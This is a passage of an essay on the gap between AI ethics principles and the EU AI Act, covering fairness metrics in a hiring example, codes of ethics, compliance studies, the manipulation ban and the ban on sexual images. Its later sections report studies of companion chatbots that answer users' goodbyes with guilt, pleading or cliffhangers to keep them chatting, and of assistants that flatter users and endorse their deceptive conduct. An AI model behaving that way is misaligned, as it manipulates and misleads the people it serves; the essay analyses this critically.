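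Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and respect for patients' autonomy grew only later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people. The Belmont Report of 1978, an American statement of research ethics, followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields with different habits and may never hear of the people their decisions affect.

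For design, the most important gap is in methods. Philosophers call fairness and dignity essentially contested concepts because people can sincerely and reasonably disagree about what they require. Doctors rarely settle a case by consulting principles directly. They rely on hospital policies, ethics committees and precedents that their colleagues have tested and revised over many years. A software team has to translate "fairness" into a number in a test largely on its own, and it has to justify each step, because people who agree that a system should be fair may still disagree about the number. Methods for building values into technology existed in 2019, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities.

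The medical profession can also punish members who ignore its standards. A negligent doctor may face a malpractice suit and lose the licence to practise. A computing association can expel a member, but in most countries that person can go on writing software.

Mittelstadt did not want to abandon principles. He proposed licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and more studies of commercial systems in use. He also wanted critics to look at companies and their business models, because engineers can only do what their employers allow.

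The comparison slightly overstates how well ethics has worked in medicine. The Tuskegee researchers belonged to a profession with a code and a long history, and neither stopped them. Mittelstadt admits that principles have not been an unqualified success in medicine. Medicine's four principles also came after many of its scandals, partly in response to the weakness of the older tradition, so AI ethics may just be at an earlier stage, though AI systems may harm people in the meantime.

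### What the AI Act has changed since 2019

One reply to Mittelstadt is that principles are useful even if they settle nothing, because they frame the debate. He agrees that they can focus public discussion on common issues and make developers aware of ethical problems. In the EU, the 2019 guidelines also influenced a binding law. Mittelstadt wrote that the approach based on principles could count as a success if AI ethics produced a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes.

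The AI Act partly meets this condition, because authorities can enforce it. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on turning the Act's requirements into automatic checks. A company that ignores these obligations therefore risks much more than an engineer who ignores a professional code.

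But the Act does not create fiduciary duties. The maker of the CV-sorting program will have to manage risks to applicants' rights, but it may otherwise put employers' interests first. Its engineers will not need a licence either. Once the high-risk duties apply, the Act will address much of Mittelstadt's complaint about accountability, at least on paper, but very little of his complaint that developers and the people they affect want different things.

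Accountability also does not determine what to build. An authority can fine a company for an unfair system only if someone has decided what fairness requires of that system. Technical standards may supply some of the detail, but standards bodies would have to choose between conflicting versions of fairness.

### A hiring filter with two groups

Suppose the CV-sorting program screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A 500 people are qualified for the job, and in group B 200 are. The program never sees which group an applicant belongs to, and it produces these results:

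| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants it selects | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants it selects | 100 | 40 |
| Everyone it selects | 500 | 200 |
| Share of the qualified it selects | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the unqualified it selects | 20% | 5% |

The company could truthfully advertise this program as fair, because qualified people from either group have the same chance of being selected, and a recruiter can trust selected candidates from both groups equally.

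A critic could just as truthfully call it unfair. An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely as one from group B to get an interview, and with it a chance to impress someone. Group B's overall selection rate is also 40% of group A's. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group.

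The obvious fixes all have drawbacks. If the program selected 500 people from each group, at most 40% of those from group B would be qualified, because group B has only 200 qualified applicants. If it selected 200 from each, at least 300 qualified people from group A would lose their chance.

The company could instead try to select the same share of unqualified applicants from each group. Selecting 20% of group B's unqualified applicants would add 160 unqualified people to the 160 qualified ones, so only half of those selected from group B would be qualified. Recruiters might soon notice and start to distrust candidates from that group. Alternatively, the company could select only 5% of group A's unqualified applicants. But if it wanted 80% of the people it selected to be qualified, it could then select only 100 of group A's 500 qualified applicants.

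### The general relation between the rates

These conflicts can arise with other numbers and even when the program is well written. For a group of N applicants, let p be the share who are qualified (the base rate). Let t be the share of qualified applicants the program selects, v the share of selected applicants who are qualified, and f the share of unqualified applicants the program selects.

1. The group contains pN qualified people, and the program selects ptN of them.
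2. These make up a share v of everyone it selects, so it selects ptN/v people in total.
3. The remaining people it selects are unqualified, and there are ptN/v − ptN of them, or ptN(1 − v)/v.
4. The group contains (1 − p)N unqualified people. Dividing by that number gives the share of them whom the program selects:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If t and v are the same for both groups but p differs, f must differ too, unless the program selects no unqualified people or no qualified ones. The overall selection rate, which is pt/v by step 2, then differs in proportion to the base rates.

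Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this relation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data, from Broward County in Florida, reoffended, so a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

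The moral weight of an error depends on where the system is used. A defendant wrongly labelled high-risk may stay in jail, while an applicant wrongly selected by a hiring program gets an interview. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates can suit hiring and university admissions but are hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. She describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A designer can use the formula to find which combinations are impossible, but not to decide which of the possible ones is fair.

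### Would more fairness tests help?

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a company can't avoid the choice by running every test it can find. They consider three families of fairness metrics: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups. If base rates differ between the groups, no useful score can fully satisfy any two of these unless it predicts perfectly.

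They also prove that no finite checklist of such tests can certify that a system is fair. Each test checks for one kind of difference between the groups' data, so groups whose data differ can pass every test on the list and still fail another.

This result is stronger mathematically than morally, because it treats any difference in the data as possible unfairness. If people in group A mention tennis in their CVs more often, some test will detect it, though the difference may not wrong anybody. Neither passing a list of tests nor failing another one proves whether a program is fair, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

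*Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 paper, treats the impossibility results as less of an obstacle. It cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences between groups instead of demanding none, and found many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting metrics at once. The impossibility results therefore don't excuse designers from trying. But Matsui Smola and Smola show that the more base rates differ, the more fairness a designer has to give up to keep the same predictive power, and the base rates in the hiring example, 50% and 20%, are far apart.

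Another possible fix is a different pass mark for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a pass mark of 0.50 for everyone, the program wrongly selects 26.7% of one group and 9.3% of the other. Lowering the second group's pass mark to 0.30 raises its figure to 26.9% and makes the two groups' miss rates nearly equal. But the program now rejects a member of the first group who scores 0.40 and selects a member of the second with the same score. By the formula above, the share of correct selections in the second group also falls, from 68.5% to about 54%.

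All these calculations assume that someone knows who is qualified. If the label comes from past recruiters' decisions, part of the gap between the groups may be due to prejudice. The gap may also reflect unequal schooling, which no hiring program can undo. One response is to resample the training data until both groups have the same base rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a study in which this appeared to produce equality on the usual measures. But a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. Changing the data to equalize the measures may therefore hide discrimination without ending it.

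### Which result does European law prefer?

A company looking to the AI Act for a fairness metric would start with Article 10, which requires providers to examine their data for bias. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that this article mainly regulates the data that goes into a system, whereas most of the fairness metrics computer scientists use compare what comes out. The Act doesn't define "bias" or specify a metric. Article 11 and its annex require providers to document the metrics they use for potentially discriminatory impacts, but leave the choice of metric to them. Article 15 covers biased outputs, but only in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, where those outputs might influence later inputs.

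In the hiring example, Article 10 would require the software company to check whether its data represents group B properly and whether the label "qualified" reflects old prejudices. These checks are useful and might change the base rates. But if the data passed them, Article 10 would not settle whether the company should select 200 people from group B or 500.

Article 9 probably gives the company somewhat more guidance than Article 10. It covers risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and a provider can hardly assess the risk of discrimination without looking at whom its program rejects. But Article 9 does not name a metric either.

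EU non-discrimination law is older than the AI Act and still applies to a system's results. Meding explains that the law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, even without intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means.

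If A and B were ethnic groups, a rejected applicant from group B could cite the selection rates of 50% and 20% as evidence of indirect discrimination. The employer would probably answer that finding qualified staff is a legitimate aim and that the program finds them equally well in both groups. A court would then have to consider whether the program's criterion for "qualified" matches the job, and whether another method would do less harm.

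If the company instead set a lower pass mark for group B, a rejected applicant from group A could complain of direct discrimination if someone from group B had passed with the same score. EU law leaves some room for measures that help disadvantaged groups, but an employer could not assume that this one was allowed. Unequal selection rates therefore seem to be a legal warning sign that calls for an explanation, but equalising them by using different pass marks seems risky. This is an inference from the general rules. Meding does not rank the metrics, and it is not yet clear how the courts will combine the AI Act with the older law.

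This uncertainty lets companies choose whichever metric makes their product look best, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The maker of the hiring program could advertise its two equal rates of 80% and leave out the others. *Governance-as-Code* sensibly suggests making developers declare each such choice, justify it against the wording of the Act, and record it as evidence. An authority could then at least see which version of fairness the company had chosen and ask why.

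Testing by the software company alone would also miss part of the problem. The base rates depend on who applies, so an employer with a different mix of applicants will get different results from the same software. Meding makes the related point that providers don't always know how their customers will use a system.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing who belongs to which group. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts the use of particularly sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex is not on its list, so it has been legally easier to compare men with women than ethnic groups with each other.

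The original AI Act had an exception for this purpose in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. Under the wider exception in the AI Omnibus's Article 4a, an employer that uses the CV-sorting program can now check its own results for ethnic bias. The European Union says it made the change because the way deployers use a system can also cause bias. The legislature also wanted providers to be able to use the exception to prepare before the high-risk duties apply.

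A company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It has to limit access to the data, record why it was necessary, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary and clearly limiting its scope, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary", but it covers a very wide range of systems.

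Another condition bars the company that processes the sensitive data from passing it to other parties, so an employer that knows its applicants' ethnicity apparently can't send that information to the software company for testing. The employer can measure the bias, but only the software company can change the program, and that company may lack the data. The amendment makes it easier to find out how a program treats different groups, but it doesn't specify which of their rates should be equal.

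### Do codes of ethics change developers' decisions?

Even a principle that gives a clear answer may not change what designers do. The best-known experiment on this tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

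The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most adapted from developers' posts in an online forum or from an earlier study of business ethics. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

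Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a developer could either download data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Of the students who saw the code, 27 out of 29 said they would stay late, as did 32 out of 34 of those who didn't.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. In dilemmas where almost everyone already chose the same action, the code could improve few answers. The samples were also too small to rule out modest effects. In the dilemma about collecting users' data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one option, compared with 46% of those who did not, and the students differed in the same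 direction (52% and 35%). A larger study could have shown whether these differences were due to chance. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

Studies in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues mention several in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. This finding is probably a better guide to the AI Act than the ACM experiment, since the Act will be enforced through inspections and fines.

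One dilemma in the ACM experiment resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned recognising the scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways too, but the researchers suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more than codes of ethics do.

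### Teams preparing for the AI Act

Researchers have begun to study how software teams deal with the Act, but so far they have only studied companies preparing for the high-risk duties. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) is the most detailed account. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a start-up that makes training software for industry. Its products were not high-risk, but its managers wanted to be ready in case future ones were.

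The researchers turned the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes discussing how to meet them. They then placed each requirement on a chart according to how much good it would do and how much work it would take.

The developers liked the requirements that helped users or themselves. They already wanted better logs to trace errors that customers reported, so they welcomed the duty to keep logs and set up a new tool for it. They also thought that telling users when they were dealing with AI was useful and easy. The company found that its product already did this, so only the documentation remained.

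Risk management, data governance and technical documentation ended up in the high-effort, low-benefit corner of the chart, which the researchers call the "Money Pit". This is worrying because risk management includes the duty to look for threats to fundamental rights, and data governance includes the duty to look for bias. The reasons were partly innocent. The team used other companies' models and trained none of its own, so it was unsure what the rules on data required of it. It also felt that its testing and code review already dealt with risks informally. But a formal process exists partly to find harms that developers don't notice in their daily work.

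After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. One said they now saw governance "less like a necessary evil". These are the opinions of a few people answering a colleague, at a company that had chosen to prepare early. The researchers followed the work for only eight weeks and did not measure whether the product treated people any better.

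Other studies suggest that many companies are less prepared. For *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, mostly in Germany, and surveyed 15 people who work on AI projects. The participants considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no systematic way to turn its duties into project requirements or to keep evidence of compliance. The sample is far too small to show how common this is across Europe.

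Internal rules don't guarantee much either. *Between Policy and Practice* (2026) examines software teams that use generative AI in their own work, under company policies shaped partly by the AI Act and the GDPR. Developers often informally worked around policies they found impractical. One company required two people to review everything the AI produced, which conflicted with the team's need to work quickly. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between the Act's fixed obligations and teams that release software every two or three weeks, and offers 12 guidelines for fitting the Act into their routine.

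Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite fieldwork by Ruster and Davis in three AI start-ups, which found that principles and practice develop together and continually influence each other. The idea of a gap between the two may therefore be too simple. The finding fits the workshop, where developers sometimes discovered they had been following a rule before they knew it existed. It also means a team's existing habits affect how it interprets the law. For example, a team that thinks of risk mainly as software errors may interpret Article 9 in the same way.

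During the workshop, the question of who benefits from each requirement came up unprompted. The developers associated formal risk management with auditors, although in a hiring program it would mainly protect applicants. A team might take risk management more seriously if it first met a few people such a program had wrongly rejected. The students' reaction to the Volkswagen case gives some reason to expect this, but neither study tested it.

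## Does the Act already reach the values said to be missing?

Particular designs are a better test of what the Act covers than comparisons between lists of principles. Four examples are a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving, an assistant that flatters people and agrees with them, a version of the CV-sorting program whose rejections no person reads, and an app that makes sexual images of real people. The principles in Recital 27 describe what is wrong with each, although they fit flattery loosely. The binding rules cover less. They ban the image app and will regulate the CV-sorting program from December 2027, but they ban manipulation by the two chatbots only where significant harm is likely.

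### The conditions of the manipulation ban

The most relevant rule for the two chatbots is Article 5(1)(a), the Act's ban on manipulation. Courts will ultimately decide what it means, but national authorities will probably start from the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. According to the guidelines, the ban should prevent AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This is very close to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, so respect for persons is already one of the official reasons for the ban.

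The wording of the ban is much narrower than the reasons for it. A practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions at the same time:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both providers and deployers. It does not cover laboratory research, so a company may build a manipulative chatbot to study it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A subliminal technique works below awareness, like an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines a person's free choice. Deceptive ones rely on false or misleading information.
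3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Despite the word "purposefully", the second condition can be met without anyone intending the manipulation. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because people giving feedback rate them highly. The ban can also apply when users notice the attempt but can't resist it. However, incidental manipulation does not count if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

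The guidelines base their test for the third condition on consumer law. An authority would normally ask how the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets. If the system tailors its messages to one person, the authority can consider the effect on that person instead. Ordinary persuasion remains legal.

The fourth condition is the most restrictive. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count. The provider must also have been able to foresee the harm. Because breaking the bans carries the Act's highest maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, the Commission wants authorities to interpret them narrowly.

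Westerstrand objects on this basis that the ban protects autonomy only where significant harm is likely. On a Kantian view, tricking someone is wrong even if they end up better off. Article 5(1)(a) would probably allow a chatbot to falsely claim there was a power cut to get its user to go to bed early, because going to bed early is unlikely to cause significant harm. Defenders can fairly reply that fines this large are not suitable for every pushy or dishonest message. But that is an argument for a milder penalty, and the Act has no general rule against milder manipulation.

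A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges. This ban also requires significant harm, and it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness and grief are not listed, so a companion app that preys on a recently widowed man of fifty would probably fall outside this ban, though the general ban on manipulation could still apply.

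### Companions that make it hard to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the best evidence on the first design. It finds that some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. A company that earns money from the time people spend in its app can easily detect the farewell and try to prolong the conversation.

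The researchers first tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies to the goodbye for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure to answer or hints at something the user would miss. They found it in 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. They found none in the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which specialises in well-being.

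They then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults each talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell message. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the app test. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

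| Reply to the goodbye | Further seconds in the chat | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Is surprised that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
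| Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The guilt-inducing plea in the last row was the least effective, lengthening the average stay by 26 seconds. The guilt people reported did not explain the effect of any of the replies. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people wrote back to complain. Many also stayed to be polite. About three-quarters of the participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply said again that they wanted to go.

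Hinting at one more thing to say was by far the most effective approach, and it worked through curiosity. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. People who received the hint did not expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than those who got a neutral goodbye.

Judging by the last column, customers can't be relied on to punish manipulative companies. Floridi suggested that ethical thinking can help companies avoid costly mistakes, and begging or threatening users does seem to be one. But the cliffhanger, the most effective trick, did not make people any more inclined to quit, so a company that simply followed its data would keep it and drop the begging.

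These experiments show that the replies influence people, but they provide little evidence about harm. The participants were paid, had only just met Jessie, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year might react much more strongly, or might have learned to ignore its pleas. The app test also doesn't show whether the companies wrote these replies deliberately or their models learned to produce them in training.

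Recital 27 covers the wrong under human agency and oversight, which includes personal autonomy. The manipulation ban applies only if several conditions are met. The companion is on the market, and its pleas look like a manipulative technique, whoever or whatever produced them. But it is doubtful that 26 seconds amounts to a material distortion of behaviour, and it is certainly not a significant harm.

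De Freitas and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the tactics match legal definitions of dark patterns, including the AI Act's wording on subliminal techniques. A plea that the user can read on the screen is not subliminal, and describing the technique settles only one of the four conditions. Still, the European Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with possible harms including suicidal behaviour. The same plea might therefore be legal in one app and part of a banned practice in another.

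Under the AI Act, a company can apparently keep making adults feel bad about logging off, as long as significant harm is unlikely and users know they are talking to a machine. The Act therefore leaves out much of what critics mean by respect. Designers also have to predict whether significant harm is likely, which is difficult because dependence develops over months and may not be obvious at first.

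### Assistants that flatter

Flattery is harder to classify, because people usually enjoy it. An assistant might call a mediocre business plan brilliant, or tell someone describing a quarrel that they were entirely in the right. The closest match in Recital 27 is again personal autonomy, since people can't decide well if their adviser agrees with whatever they say. Societal well-being also fits to some extent. None of the seven principles mentions honesty, and transparency concerns the system more than the truth of what it tells people.

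In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right about a conflict and less willing to repair it. In one of the experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

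The participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings is therefore likely to make it more flattering. This seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the assistant overly agreeable. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

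The Commission warns in its guidelines that systems can learn manipulation from human feedback, which is almost exactly this mechanism. If a company's own tests showed that ratings were producing flattery and it did nothing, it could hardly call the flattery incidental. But everyday flattery would still not meet the other conditions. Praising a bad poem does little harm. Someone might lose a friend because an assistant took their side in a quarrel, and the harm to the friend counts too, but an authority would probably not consider it significant.

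The ban might apply in more extreme cases. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits a user's weaknesses and encourages them to exercise without rest or water, leading to a heart attack. The company would be liable even if it never intended the harm, if it could reasonably have expected some users to follow the advice and had not taken proper precautions. The same reasoning could apply to an assistant that praised a user's reckless plan to invest all their savings, though an authority would have to show that the praise affected the decision.

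Articles 8 to 15 cover high-risk systems, and a general assistant is not one merely because it answers questions, so they mostly don't help. The makers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the voluntary code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation as one. But systemic risks involve harm on a very large scale.

Supervision at least has become simpler. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office is now the only supervisor of systems built on a model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. One office can therefore decide when flattery becomes manipulation for most of the best-known assistants, although the Act's present wording would not let it act against most flattery.

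### What consumer and platform law add

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that it was meant to work alongside other EU laws. The European Commission stresses that the Act leaves those laws intact, and that a practice the Act does not ban may still be illegal under them. For manipulative chatbots, the most important of these laws is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005.

The directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. It doesn't require proof that a particular customer changed their mind or that anyone suffered significant harm. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. Such decisions include more than purchases. The Commission's guidance on the directive also counts decisions to keep using a service,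 such as continuing to scroll through a feed.

A guilt-inducing goodbye from a commercial companion app could therefore break consumer law even if it is legal under the AI Act, especially if the companion shows advertisements or sells extras. This is a strong reply to Westerstrand because it removes the harm threshold she objects to, but it works less well for flattery. Calling a subscriber's poem wonderful may keep them subscribed, but an answer the user asked for may not be a commercial practice.

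The directive also has a weakness for designers, because it assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A company could argue that such a person knows a chatbot has no feelings to hurt. Yet ordinary adults in the experiments apologised to Jessie and reassured it, which suggests otherwise. Courts can consider such evidence, but until they do, designers have to guess how they would apply a general rule from 2005 to a chatbot's goodbye.

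The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. This resembles the missing rule, but it applies only to services that store and publish what their users post, and it doesn't cover practices already covered by the consumer directive or data protection law. A social network is clearly a platform, but an app in which one person talks privately to one chatbot probably isn't. A service where users publish characters for each other might partly be one.

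New legislation may fill some of these gaps. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act against dark patterns and addictive design, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Any proposal still has to pass Parliament and the member states, so it can't protect anyone yet. The AI Office also updated the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November on a planned EU KIDS Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). At the same meeting, members discussed AI companions as a possible subject for future advice, which suggests that work on companions is at an early stage.

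Together, these laws make the AI Act's narrow manipulation ban look more reasonable as legislation, but they give less support to the claim that the Act's own principles are enough. A company that checked its companion only against the AI Act could conclude that the guilt messages were fine and then lose a case under consumer law.

### Rejections that nobody reads

Suppose the CV-sorting program makes as many errors about men as about women, and the employer sends its rejections automatically, without a recruiter looking at them. This wrong falls under human agency and oversight in Recital 27. It is not discrimination, since the program might pass a fairness test. Transparency is also relevant if applicants don't know that a machine rejected them.

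Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the software company will have to make human oversight possible, and the employer will have to assign it to competent people. The employer will also have to tell applicants that it uses the system, and rejected applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role.

None of this clearly requires a person to read each rejection. Article 14 requires two people to check certain biometric identifications, but it has no such rule for hiring. An employer could argue that a trained recruiter who studies the program's weekly results and can switch it off is overseeing it effectively. Such oversight might well catch a fault that affects hundreds of people, but it would not help the applicant whose two-year gap has a good explanation.

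Data protection law already gives that applicant more protection. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. A company can't easily avoid the rule by naming a recruiter as the decision-maker. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a credit agency's automatic score can count as such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning probably covers a ranking that a recruiter almost always accepts.

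The right has exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automation to produce a shortlist. The employer must then let applicants give their point of view, contest the decision and have a person review it. Applicants who don't object may therefore never have their applications read by a person. Anyone who thinks every applicant is owed some human attention would find this inadequate, but it does provide a remedy in the worst cases.

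The GDPR partly covers the hours of tests that no employer reads. Companies may collect only the personal data they need for their purpose, and the Court of Justice has held that a candidate's exam answers are personal data. If nobody uses the answers, the employer has no good reason to collect them. The case is harder if the program scores the tests but the scores barely affect the result, because the employer can then claim a purpose even if the tests seem pointless to the applicant.

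Defenders have a stronger case on this design than on the other three. The law already recognises the wrong and provides a remedy, although most of that law is older than the AI Act. The conduct that remains legal is mostly inconsiderate treatment, such as a curt rejection letter, a tedious test that serves some purpose, or a human review available only on request.

### The ban on sexual images of real people

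The Act's new ban on sexual images, in force since 2 December 2026, followed a scandal involving Grok, the social network X's chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* reports that X users created and shared large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls after Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. Authorities opened investigations under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR almost immediately, while campaigners called for stronger rules.

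Few people would doubt that Recital 27 already covered apps that digitally undress women in photographs. It mentions dignity, autonomy and privacy, and its fairness principle adds gender equality. But no ban in the original Act clearly applied to these apps. The manipulation ban concerns systems that distort somebody's behaviour, and an app like this violates a woman's dignity without distorting her behaviour.

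The amending law therefore added two bans to Article 5. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is the same as for manipulation.

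The ban covers apps made for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures out of it without significant technical changes, and its provider has not taken adequate precautions. The precautions the European Union mentions are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that comes to light. The ban is therefore a design requirement for general image generators too.

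Unlike the manipulation ban, the new ban does not require proof of significant harm in each case. The legislature decided that making such images without consent is harmful enough to justify a general ban, citing the victims' dignity and autonomy among its reasons. Authorities mainly have to determine whether the person agreed. This is much closer to what critics mean by respect, and it shows that a legislature can protect dignity in a binding rule if it describes a particular practice precisely.

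That precision also limits the rule, which does not cover cartoons, pictures of people nobody can identify, or realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. An app that makes a realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini without her consent would therefore fall outside this ban, although data protection law or her rights over her own image might help her. Companies will have to wait for guidance on other borderline cases. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

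The ban also covers private users less clearly than some reports suggest. Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026) write in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* that it targets the people who create such images as well as the companies. But the ban on use applies only to deployers, which excludes purely personal use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add that criminal activity never counts as purely personal. Whether a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate breaks the AI Act may therefore depend on national criminal law.

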